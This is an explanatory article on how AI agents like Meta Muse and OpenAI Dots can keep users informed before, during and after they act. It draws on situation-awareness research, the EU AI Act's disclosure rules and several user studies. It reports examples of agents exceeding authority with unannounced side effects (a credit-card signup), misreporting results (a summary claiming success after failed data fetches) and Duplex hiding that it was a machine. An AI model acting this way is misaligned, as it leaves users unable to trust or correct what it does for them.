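# Transparency in AI agents: what users need to know before, during and after an agent acts

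## What an agent's user needs to know

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or accounts to act on a person's behalf, such as by sending an email, buying a ticket, changing a file or filling in a form on a website. Transparency means giving people the information they need to understand, predict and correct the agent, in a form they can use. Researchers worked on this problem long before current agents existed, mostly with pilots, people supervising robots and people talking to computers, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

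A chatbot that only answers leaves the user to act, but an agent can act for the user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates the difference with an email to a coworker. The chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could in theory receive the coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. With the chatbot, the user reads the text before the coworker does because the user has to press "send". The agent removes that check, so the user has none unless the designers add one.

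Agents also work through many steps. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for a holiday within a budget. The agent looks up destinations, emails hotels to negotiate prices and books the result through a web browser. If it gets the month wrong at the start, every later step will use the wrong month, and the confirmation page will still look normal. Several of these steps also change things outside the conversation. A user can ignore a bad answer but can't take back an email that a hotel has already read. The user is often doing something else while the agent works, since that is much of the appeal of using one.

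### Personal agents on sale in late 2026

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 as a feature of ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. In December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. What a dot may do depends on the accounts its user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, lists browsing the web, sending email and making purchases. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. Dots start some of this work without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks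 the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Meta had released its own agent, Muse, to adults in the United States three weeks before Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. Users choose which apps it connects to and how much access it has, such as whether it may only read their email or also send it.

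Both products have user controls. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Dots use read-only tools for unprompted research, and users can set rules that require approval for an action or block it. Users can also view background work and stop or redirect a task. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, however, and they don't show whether people understand what the agent is doing. Meta is fairly frank about the remaining risk. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that letting the software run unattended on staff inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned", and warns that "Muse can and will still make mistakes".

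### A cancelled flight

In a hypothetical case, an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight. The traveller asks an agent, by voice, to rebook the flight for under $300 and tell the hotel about the later arrival, then puts the phone away. A wrong booking would cost the traveller $200 to undo.

The case relies on features that agents already have. Dots and Muse can both buy things and send email, and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post for Dots, mentions voice calls as one way to talk to a dot. The request is difficult because it leaves so much open. Does $300 cap the full price of the new ticket, or only what the traveller pays on top of the refund for the old one? Does it include a suitcase? Would the traveller accept a dawn departure, or one from the city's other airport? The message to the hotel also depends on the flight, since the agent cannot give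 a correct arrival time until it has settled the booking. If it books the wrong flight and then writes to the hotel, the $200 pays for undoing the ticket but does not correct the message.

### Why publishing documents is not enough

AI companies often use "transparency" differently, to mean publishing documents about a model. The usual document is the model card, which describes the model's intended uses, how its developers trained it and how it scored on tests. Bansal and colleagues doubt that casual users get much from model cards, and note that the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is over 60 pages long.

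A model card's length is a smaller problem than its narrow scope. It describes one component, but the traveller is using that component together with tools, connected accounts, stored preferences and any rules the traveller set earlier. The component can also change without any action by the user. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began sending different Dots tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. A traveller who had studied one model's documentation could not assume that the same model was booking the flight.

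When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset on leaves, it plotted simulated data. The system could browse the web, but the command line where it ran its code had no internet access. The statement "ChatGPT can browse the web" was true, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it here. Readers needed a plain notice beside the chart that the numbers were not real. Systems have improved a great deal since 2024, but the example still shows the difference between two meanings of transparency, disclosing what a system can do and disclosing what it actually did.

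Sheasha's account, a 20-minute read by Meta's estimate, explains in detail how Meta keeps Muse away from its users' passwords. Security researchers and journalists can use that detail, but a traveler waiting at the airport needs a sentence or two about their flight.

### Awareness and trust

Situation awareness, an idea from research on automation, can help decide which sentence or two an agent should show its user. It means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose model of it is the most widely used, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a traveller plans to fly this evening, but the agent selects a flight at 6:40 tomorrow morning. Perception is seeing that time on the screen. Comprehension is understanding that the trip has moved from evening to morning. Projection is realising that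 tonight's hotel room will be empty and that the hotel may treat the traveller as a no-show. A complete log of the agent's clicks would support only perception, and the traveller would have to work out the rest.

The concept was developed in aviation, where the pilot sits in front of the instruments. A personal agent's user has usually been away and has to work out everything that happened from a notification. Automation also tends to reduce awareness because it leaves people to monitor, which they do badly when little seems to happen. Critics have complained that the concept can explain anything, because an error is blamed on lost awareness and then treated as proof that awareness was lost. Experimenters can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring awareness separately from performance, for example by asking people questions about the state of the task.

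A traveller who knows how one task is going must still decide how closely to check the next, and that depends on trust. In an influential 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Too much trust leads to overreliance, as when a traveller accepts the wrong flight without looking. A traveller who spends half an hour redoing a search that the agent had done correctly trusts it too little, which is underreliance. Making users more trusting therefore does not necessarily help them.

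Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base their trust:

- **Performance** is what the system does and has done, including how reliably. For the traveller, this is how often the agent has rebooked flights correctly, ideally flights like this one.
- **Process** is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. An agent that checks live fares on the airline's own site deserves more trust on price than one that reads a search page from an hour ago.
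- **Purpose** is what the designers built the system for and whether the present use falls within that intention. An agent meant for finding fares may be a poor choice for changing an existing ticket, and one that earns its maker a commission on certain airlines raises a different worry.

A good record is the most persuasive of the three but the least reliable guide to new kinds of task. Ten correct bookings of simple return tickets are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a cancelled flight with a refund pending, so the traveller has to reason from the agent's process instead. That only works if the agent's account of its process is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the behaviour.

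*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) builds a three-level model of agent transparency on Endsley's levels. It warns that badly calibrated trust leads operators to misuse automation or stop using it, sometimes with catastrophic results. The paper is mostly about military robots, where far more than $200 is at stake. It also describes a later proposal by Lee to show people the purpose, process and performance in a simplified form, such as a single graphical display, so that the information does not overwhelm them. This proposal carries over easily to consumer products.

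### Common ground

Awareness and trust both require the traveller and the agent to be working on the same task. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term "common ground" for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people need in order to communicate, and "grounding" for the process of building it. When people talk, one person presents something and the other shows acceptance, often just by nodding. Brennan later applied the idea to computers. A computer doesn't nod, but people still need evidence that it has understood them, and when an interface gives poor feedback, they have to do the work of checking for themselves.

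If the agent answers the flight request with "OK, I'm on it", the traveller learns only that it has received some request. A more useful reply would say that it will look for a flight tonight or tomorrow costing at most $300 in total, with one suitcase. The traveller could then correct any misunderstanding in a few words before the agent acts. Bansal and colleagues base their analysis on common ground, by which they mean practical alignment about goals, plans and the state of the world. They do not suggest that agents understand things in the way humans do.

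### Before, during and after the task

Bansal and colleagues derive twelve challenges from this starting point, each phrased as a question. Five concern what the agent must tell the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is currently doing, whether it caused side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. Three concern what the user must tell the agent: the goal, the preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time. The remaining four apply throughout: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to consider.

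The challenges matter to different degrees before, during and after a task, and most of the questions belong to one of those stages. "What is the agent about to do?" and "What is it currently doing?" differ only in timing, but the timing changes what a designer can offer. Before the agent acts, the user can be given a plan to approve, and while it acts, a live summary and a way to intervene. Some questions, such as those about side effects, belong to more than one stage. In one of the paper's examples, an agent books a flight and also signs its user up for a credit card because the card brings a better deal. Telling the user afterwards is better than not telling them, but they would surely have wanted to know first, and Bansal and colleagues accept that an agent must announce some side effects in advance.

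The paper should carry only the weight of a list of challenges. Researchers, most of them at Microsoft, drew the list from their own experience of building agents and from earlier research, and they say it is not exhaustive. Most of the scenarios are imagined. The paper suggests remedies, such as plans that need approval and summaries of what the agent changed, but reports no experiment on whether any of them helps users. It is a good source of questions, but readers will need other sources to answer them.

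Applied to the cancelled flight, the questions come out as follows.

| Stage | Question | What the traveller needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What can the agent do? | Whether it can pay for a ticket and write to the hotel from the connected accounts, or can only search and draft |
| Before | Has it understood the goal and the limits? | Which booking it will replace, what it counts towards the $300, and which times and airports it will consider |
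| Before | What is it about to do? | The exact flight and full price, before it pays, and that a mistake will cost $200 to undo |
| During | What is it doing now? | Whether it is searching, waiting for an answer or already paying, whether anything has gone wrong (no seats left under $300, say), and how to stop it |
| After | Did it achieve the goal? | Whether the airline has confirmed the seat, and whether the hotel has replied or the agent has merely sent a message |
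| After | Were there side effects? | What happened to the old ticket, its refund and any return leg, and whether the agent opened an account or accepted an extra charge |
| After | What should it do differently next time? | How to correct it ("no flights before seven"), and whether it has stored the correction |

The payment is a more important dividing line in the table than the boundaries between stages. Before the agent pays, the traveller can correct a misunderstanding in one sentence, but afterwards the mistake costs $200. This is a reason to show the traveller the flight and the price just before the agent pays, and to hold back much of the rest until the traveller asks. Bansal and colleagues describe an imagined agent with the opposite policy, which manages a user's social media accounts and reports every draft, schedule change and trend. Among dozens of such updates, the user overlooks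 that the agent has moved a post to the day of a sensitive industry event, where it causes a backlash.

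## Saying what the agent is and what it can do

Before an agent starts work, people need to know that they are dealing with an AI, whose instructions it is following, and what it can and cannot do. In the cancelled-flight case, both the traveller and the hotel receptionist need this information. The traveller chose the agent and has probably used it before, but the receptionist had no say in the choice and may not know that agents make phone calls until one calls the front desk.

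### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The broadest legal duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Its first paragraph requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. In the flight case, the duty falls on the agent's maker, not the traveller, who is using it privately. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

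This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) warns companies that it did not postpone the disclosure duty. Its one change to Article 50 gave makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks in their output. That extension has now expired. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

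The Act does not mention agents, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, but guidelines published by the European Commission (2026) in July cover them. Under the guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it is acting for. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet, so they should build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a human. The guidelines are not binding, although Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape enforcement. Article 50 includes the duty to disclose that an agent is an AI but not the duty to name the person behind it, so the duty to name that person has a weaker legal basis.

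Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission interprets "obvious" narrowly, to mean that there is "almost no doubt". A coding tool available only to professional developers meets this standard, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not, because people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

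Even though the traveller's app is advertised as AI, its maker would take a risk by not having the agent say that it is AI. The guidelines' exception for obvious cases does not apply when the public using a product includes children, older people or others who may find the AI harder to recognise, and the users of a consumer app could include all of these. The maker can avoid the risk by having the agent disclose that it is AI, which takes only a four-word sentence.

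### Two American state laws

State laws in the United States are narrower. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only when the operator intends to deceive people, and an operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose this when a customer clearly asks. Only licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked, and only in certain high-risk dealings.

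Both laws mainly address businesses that use bots to deal with consumers. In the cancelled flight example, the consumer has the agent, and it deals with a person at the business. Utah's rule protects customers, and the receptionist is not a customer. California's covers online communication, so it does not seem to apply to a phone call. A company that followed only these two laws could probably let its agent ring hotels without saying that it was an AI.

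### The person who did not choose the agent

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In the recordings Google played at its developer conference, Duplex called a hair salon and a restaurant in a human-sounding voice, with "um" and "mm-hmm" in the right places, and never told the staff it was a machine. Critics accused Google of deceiving the staff. Within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself, and in demonstrations that summer it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service.

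Duplex also showed that "this is an AI" can be wrong. Google told *The New York Times* in 2019 that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that people stepped in on about 15% of the calls the software started. Because a person may take over after the agent has introduced itself as an AI, the agent has to announce the handover too.

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that an agent is an AI. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported on a field experiment with sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot sold as much as proficient human workers when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%.

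Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* describes an experiment by Zoe Purcell and colleagues that found no such penalty. Strangers exchanged messages and then real money, and labelling a message as AI-assisted did not reduce the amount people sent to its writer. Neither Purcell's result nor Luo's applies well to the hotel call. Purcell's participants knew that a person had sent the message, and Luo's customers were hearing a sales pitch, whereas a receptionist has some reason to want to know when a guest will arrive. If receptionists do hang up on agents, that is their decision, and the agent should tell the traveller.

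For phone calls, the European Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start. A special tone is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant", which could describe a person. Ropes & Gray says "agent" is also too vague. Here it would also be misleading, because a travel agent is usually a human being. Speaking to a new listener counts as a first interaction, so if the receptionist passes the phone to a manager, the agent must introduce itself again.

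Email needs a label at the top. The guidelines make an exception if a person has properly reviewed the text and sent it as the main correspondent. A traveller who taps "approve" on a notification may not meet that standard, so keeping the label is safer.

A suitable opening for the hotel call would be:

> "Hello. I'm an AI agent calling for Jo Martin, who has a room with you tonight. The airline cancelled Jo's flight, and the new one lands at nine tomorrow morning. Could you keep the booking open? I can't agree to any extra charges."

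The last sentence is there because the receptionist can't see what Jo has authorised or tell whether the call comes on Jo's behalf. The guidelines suggest that agents carry verifiable digital credentials where feasible, but someone answering a hotel phone has no obvious way to check one. A booking reference and a number for reaching Jo would be more useful.

### Why a list of abilities does not work

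The traveller already knows who the agent is working for and mainly needs to know what it can do. People can skim a menu on a screen, but they hear a spoken list one item at a time and have to remember the first items until it ends. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, link this difficulty to earlier findings that people form simple ideas of what voice assistants can do and then don't develop them.

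The list is much longer for a general agent. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, too many to read out to a user. Even a full list wouldn't tell the traveller whether the agent could rebook the flight, since that depends on which accounts are connected and whether it can change a ticket on the airline's site. The answer can also change from week to week, as it did when dots gained the use of a password manager. An agent should therefore base its statement on its current permissions rather than on text written at launch.

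Publishing the list on a help page is unlikely to solve the problem. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 university students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students had learned to write prompts mainly by trial and error, with some tips from friends and social media, and none mentioned using the vendor's guidance. When Copilot did not return what they wanted, they often blamed their wording. A traveller with the same habit might keep rephrasing a request for a refund that the agent cannot obtain.

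### Two experiments on explaining abilities

In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn more from an agent that talks about its abilities. They analysed data from 52 people, each of whom had three spoken conversations with an agent that helped them choose a recipe. When the basic version failed to understand something, it asked the person to repeat it. The other version explained what it had understood or expected. It also suggested quicker ways to make requests. For example, if someone added three ingredients one by one, it mentioned that they could name several at once. After each conversation, participants rated whether the agent had each of six abilities, four of which it actually had.

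People who heard the explanations spoke in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words against 4.8 for the others, but they did not know more about the agent. Both groups finished at about 3.7 on a scale from −6 (wrong about everything) to 6 (right about everything). Both had improved over the three conversations, so people seem to have learned mostly from using the agent. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The questionnaire also measured only knowledge that people could state, so some may have learned a better way of talking to the agent without being able to describe it.

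One participant asked the agent to read a recipe aloud, which it couldn't do. Because the agent had misheard other requests, the participant could not tell whether it lacked the ability or had misunderstood again. The agent's replies, which a language model rephrased to sound natural, could also be misleading. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, the agent might mention winter in its reply but filter only for carrots.

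*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment with a different system, a humanoid robot waiter that seated people and took their orders. The analysis covered 113 participants. When something went wrong, one version of the robot apologised and carried on, while another explained what it had heard and what it had expected. The third version began by briefly telling guests that it would seat them and take their order, that it might mishear, and that they should repeat the information if it did.

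Participants enjoyed the robot with the opening statement more than the one that only apologised, rating it 3.9 out of 5 against 3.3, and were more willing to use it again. They also said more per turn from the first conversation onwards. They did not find it easier to use, nor did they trust its performance more. The robot that explained itself only after trouble did not score significantly better than the apologetic one, but this may have been bad luck. In a sample of ten recordings of each, it badly misunderstood people seven times, against three for the apologetic robot. It also detected no problem when it failed to hear someone at all, so it explained nothing in those cases.

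People spoke at greater length in both experiments, but neither experiment settles whether an opening statement leaves people better informed. Only the recipe experiment tested what people knew, and its agent made no opening statement. In the robot experiment, which did have an opening statement, people only reported whether they felt they understood the robot.

### What to say first and what can wait

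Longer requests are useful because they answer questions the agent would otherwise have to ask, as when a traveller says "tonight or early tomorrow, under $300 with a suitcase". But a false belief about an agent that spends money does more harm than one about a recipe finder, so it matters when users are told what the agent is and what it can do.

An opening statement reaches people who would not know what to ask, but it has room for only a few facts. Examples are easier to absorb, because "you can say 'find me anything that lands before noon'" shows users both what the agent can do and how to ask for it. Seymour and colleagues cite an experiment by Brachman and colleagues in which people did better at their tasks after seeing how others had phrased successful requests than after reading how the system worked. Neither kind of help much improved their general understanding of the system. Examples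 also leave out the agent's limits, so a traveller who hears that it can rebook flights may well assume that it can get the refund too.

Help is most relevant at the moment the user needs it. Giving it then suits a recipe search, where the user is present and a failed request wastes a few seconds. The traveller, however, has put the phone away. If the agent discovers at 11 p.m. that it cannot pay, its explanation will go unread while the last seats sell.

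The opening should therefore contain whatever might change the traveller's decision to hand over the task, and the rest can wait until it comes up. For the cancelled flight, that could be:

> "I'm an AI agent. I can search for flights, pay with your saved card, and phone or email your hotel. I can't claim the refund on your old ticket; you'll need to ask the airline for that. I'll check with you on your phone before I pay."

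This takes about 20 seconds to say. It leaves out what happens to the recording of the traveller's voice and how sure the agent is about any particular fare, which need their own explanations. A bad version is just as easy to write:

> "Hi, I'm Sky, your personal travel assistant! I can help with flights, hotels, cars, restaurants and lots more. Just tell me what you need and I'll take care of everything."

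Calling Sky an "assistant" does not tell the traveller that it is an AI. "Help with flights" could mean finding a flight or paying for one, so the traveller can't tell whether Sky will spend their money. The traveller may also take "everything" to include the refund, and so never ask the airline for it.

Someone who uses the agent every week will not want to hear even the good version of the introduction each time. The guidelines ask for disclosure at the start of each session, which "AI agent here" would cover. The agent could then mention only what has changed, such as a saved card that expired last month.

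## Showing what the agent is doing, why, and what comes next

Once the traveller has handed over the task, the agent could report dozens of things, such as each search, each fare it rejected and each page that failed to load, but the traveller may look at the phone for only a few seconds. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory had a similar problem with soldiers who supervise robots while doing other work. They addressed it with the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what an agent could show into three levels.

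### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Each level of their model supports one of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What the interface shows | For the cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "I plan to book the 6:40 flight tomorrow morning. It costs $284 with one suitcase. I haven't paid yet." |
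| 2. Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it is working within | "Both flights left tonight from your airport cost more than $300, which I took as the limit for the whole ticket." |
| 3. What comes next | The results it predicts, the chance of success, and how uncertain the predictions are | "You would land at nine. The hotel may treat you as a no-show tonight, and I don't know yet whether it will keep your room." |

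Each level lets the traveller catch a different mistake. For instance, a traveller who meant $300 on top of the refund would see from the agent's reason that it had misunderstood the budget and ruled out tonight's flights unnecessarily.

Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can understand a change of flight without first noticing it. Chen and colleagues don't require an interface to show each level before the next. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A traveller running for a train could manage with "6:40 tomorrow, $284, hotel may release your room" and read the reason later.

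They expected extra information to take people more effort to read, though the agent can reduce some of that effort by doing calculations for them. They did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a clear display of an unreliable agent should lower it. A display should therefore be judged by whether people accept the agent's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. Several later experiments also reported that trust rose, but that is a separate result from people judging the suggestions correctly.

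### Freezing the task to ask questions

Asking people whether they feel informed is a poor way to find out what they have understood, because someone can feel well informed and still have a date wrong. The best-known alternative is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation without warning and blanks the screens, so that people have to answer questions about the situation from memory. The experimenter then checks their answers against the true state of the simulation.

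For the cancelled flight, a perception question would be "What day does the new flight leave?" A comprehension question would be "Why did the agent pass over tonight's flights?" A projection question would be "What happens to your hotel room if nobody reaches the hotel tonight?"

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, list three types of awareness measure: direct probes such as SAGAT, people's own ratings, and behavioural signs such as where people look. They repeat earlier advice to combine methods, since no single one captures all three levels of awareness.

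SAGAT interrupts the task, and it needs a scenario whose true state the experimenter knows. Neither is much of an obstacle when testing a personal agent. Interruptions matter less because the user is usually away while the agent works, and a designer can use a made-up booking as the scenario. The designer can show someone a notification about the booking, take back the phone, and ask what the agent is doing, why, and what comes next.

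### What the robot experiments found

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews three research programmes that used the SAT model. One studied the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and decides for itself how to reach the rally point. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through a display of icons. The display had four versions, and each participant used all four. The simplest showed the robot's current state and plans. Each of the others built on the previous version, adding first the main reason for the robot's choice, then its predictions about time and resources, and finally its uncertainty.

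The experimenters asked SAGAT-style questions. When the display added predictions to plans and reasons, participants understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its future state more accurately. Perhaps people follow a reason more easily when they can see its expected result. The gains were modest, with the choice of display accounting for 6% to 7% of the variation in scores (η² between 0.06 and 0.07). Participants knew the basic facts about equally well with all four versions. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between versions.

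Participants in that study only had to follow what the robot was doing. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students directing a group of unmanned vehicles had to accept or reject an agent's suggested plans, some of them wrong. One version of the interface showed only the plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also gave predictions and their uncertainty. The students were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones with the third version, and they took no longer to respond and reported no more workload.

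Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. People again made the best decisions when the interface showed everything, including the uncertainty, and their workload again did not rise. But this time they responded more slowly as the interface showed more. The layout may partly explain this. Mercado's interface used text, a pie chart and the vehicle symbols on the map, whereas the new one put most of the extra information in a separate area below the map, where people had to go to read it.

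Showing uncertainty helped people who were choosing between plans, but not people who were only monitoring a robot. The traveller is also choosing between plans just before the agent pays, and a few extra seconds of reading are worth spending when a mistake costs $200.

The experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person guide a convoy of robotic vehicles, show that more detail can also do harm. In earlier research, people had become complacent when RoboLeader had a lot of autonomy, going along with it without checking. The experimenters tried three kinds of message. The first only recommended a change of route. The second added the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The third also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

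Participants who got the reason alone chose better routes and were less complacent, without feeling that they were working harder. Those who were also told the age of the information did about as badly as those given no reason, and both of these groups reported more trust in the agent than the group given the reason alone. According to the review, this happened because the age was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may since have cleared or thickened. Similarly, a traveller who reads "Fare checked 1 hour ago" can't tell whether the fare has changed.

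In that experiment, participants had no information about the new route except what they were given. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the benefit of the reasons largely disappeared. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when they received reasons. Reasons therefore seem most useful to someone who cannot see the facts directly, such as a traveller reading a notification.

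How the agent words its reason may also matter. Daronnat et al. (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. For example, an agent gives a descriptive explanation when it writes "Tonight's flights from your airport cost $340" and a prescriptive one when it writes "take the morning flight."

All these tasks were simulations, mostly military, and the planning studies used students. Professionals have knowledge that could change what they need from a display. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024) studied 34 ship navigators as they interpreted information from an autonomous system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. It measured awareness, mental workload and task performance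 separately, which is sensible because a display can improve one of these while making another worse.

### Waiting for a language-model agent

The robot displays had a fixed set of symbols, and the operator sat in front of them. An agent that runs on a language model instead leaves a trace, a record of its written reasoning, tool calls, results and messages that can run to many pages. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But the interviewees mostly found the traces illegible. One without a technical background had given up and said, "I basically trust it." Pu and colleagues also cite research by Fernandes and colleagues showing that wordy reasoning traces can make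 people perform worse and misjudge how well they are doing.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat. It picks out decisions the user's prompt left open, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions about the run, but it cannot change the work. Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and the other half built small web tools. Waits for the agent typically lasted a little over a minute.

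| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away" (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I made more progress on the task" | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" | 4.5 | 5.0 (not significant) |
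| Noticing unrequested choices by the AI | 5.0 | 6.0 (not significant) |

Sidecar kept people on the task but doubled the mental demand they reported, and it did not clearly improve how well they felt they understood the agent. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, and six people said in interviews that they had caught an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. The study did not test their understanding with SAGAT-style questions.

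The interviews also suggest which decisions are worth showing. A designer had deliberately left the algorithm in her web tool to the agent and didn't need details about it, but she wanted to know where the agent got the spacing and the font. Similarly, the traveller cares which airport the agent searched, not which website it used. A second interviewee was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop when suggestions kept arriving.

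A side panel doesn't help someone whose phone is in their pocket, and spoken progress reports have their own problems. But Sidecar's idea of extracting decisions from the trace, so that the user doesn't have to find them, still applies.

### Choices the agent makes silently

The traveller's request did not mention airports. Suppose the agent searches only the cancelled flight's departure airport and never considers the city's other one. The traveller cannot tell from its proposal of the 6:40 flight that the agent made this choice.

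In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers who use agents for long projects. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another traced an invalid experiment to a single wrong line of code, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

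Atlas is a system that draws an agent's run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with a reason for each one it closed. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs on their own topics, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 postponed options and 6 ruled-out ones.

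The chat log in the ordinary workspace contained the same abandoned options, but people often could not find them. With Atlas, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0, and workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. These figures are also self-reported, and the study did not check whether people had understood the runs correctly. Three of the 14 participants preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping their place.

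A case from a later trial, in which six people used Atlas for about a week, is more informative than the ratings. One user thought from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to fetch the intended data. An AI travel agent's summary could mislead in the same way by reporting "hotel informed" after its email to the hotel had bounced.

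A running list of an agent's searches may leave out the most important choices it makes without telling the user. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents research tasks and a short description of the user, then changed one fact in the description and compared what the agents did. In 363 of 390 comparisons, the agents looked into the same broad question for both versions of the user. Their final recommendations differed much more clearly than their searches.

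When the researchers tracked two facts about a user at once, none of 266 search requests reflected both facts, but 25 of the 29 final reports that they could classify did. This comparison needs care because a single search is naturally narrower than a whole report. Language models also did most of the classifying. The surviving records of the human check cover only 13 items, and the larger totals in the paper were scaled up from those results.

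Still, the finding makes sense for the flight, because a traveller who reads "Searching for flights to Boston" can't tell whether the agent will allow for a suitcase or avoid an early start. Looking at drafts wouldn't help much in deep research either, because in 84 of the 86 runs with both searches and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft only after its last search. The user can best see how an agent has applied their preferences when it proposes something, so the proposal should state those preferences.

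### Showing the options it did not take

Even when a proposal states its assumptions, users have to think of the alternatives themselves, and they rarely do. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds it correct and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the class faces a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the pupils lived in the state.

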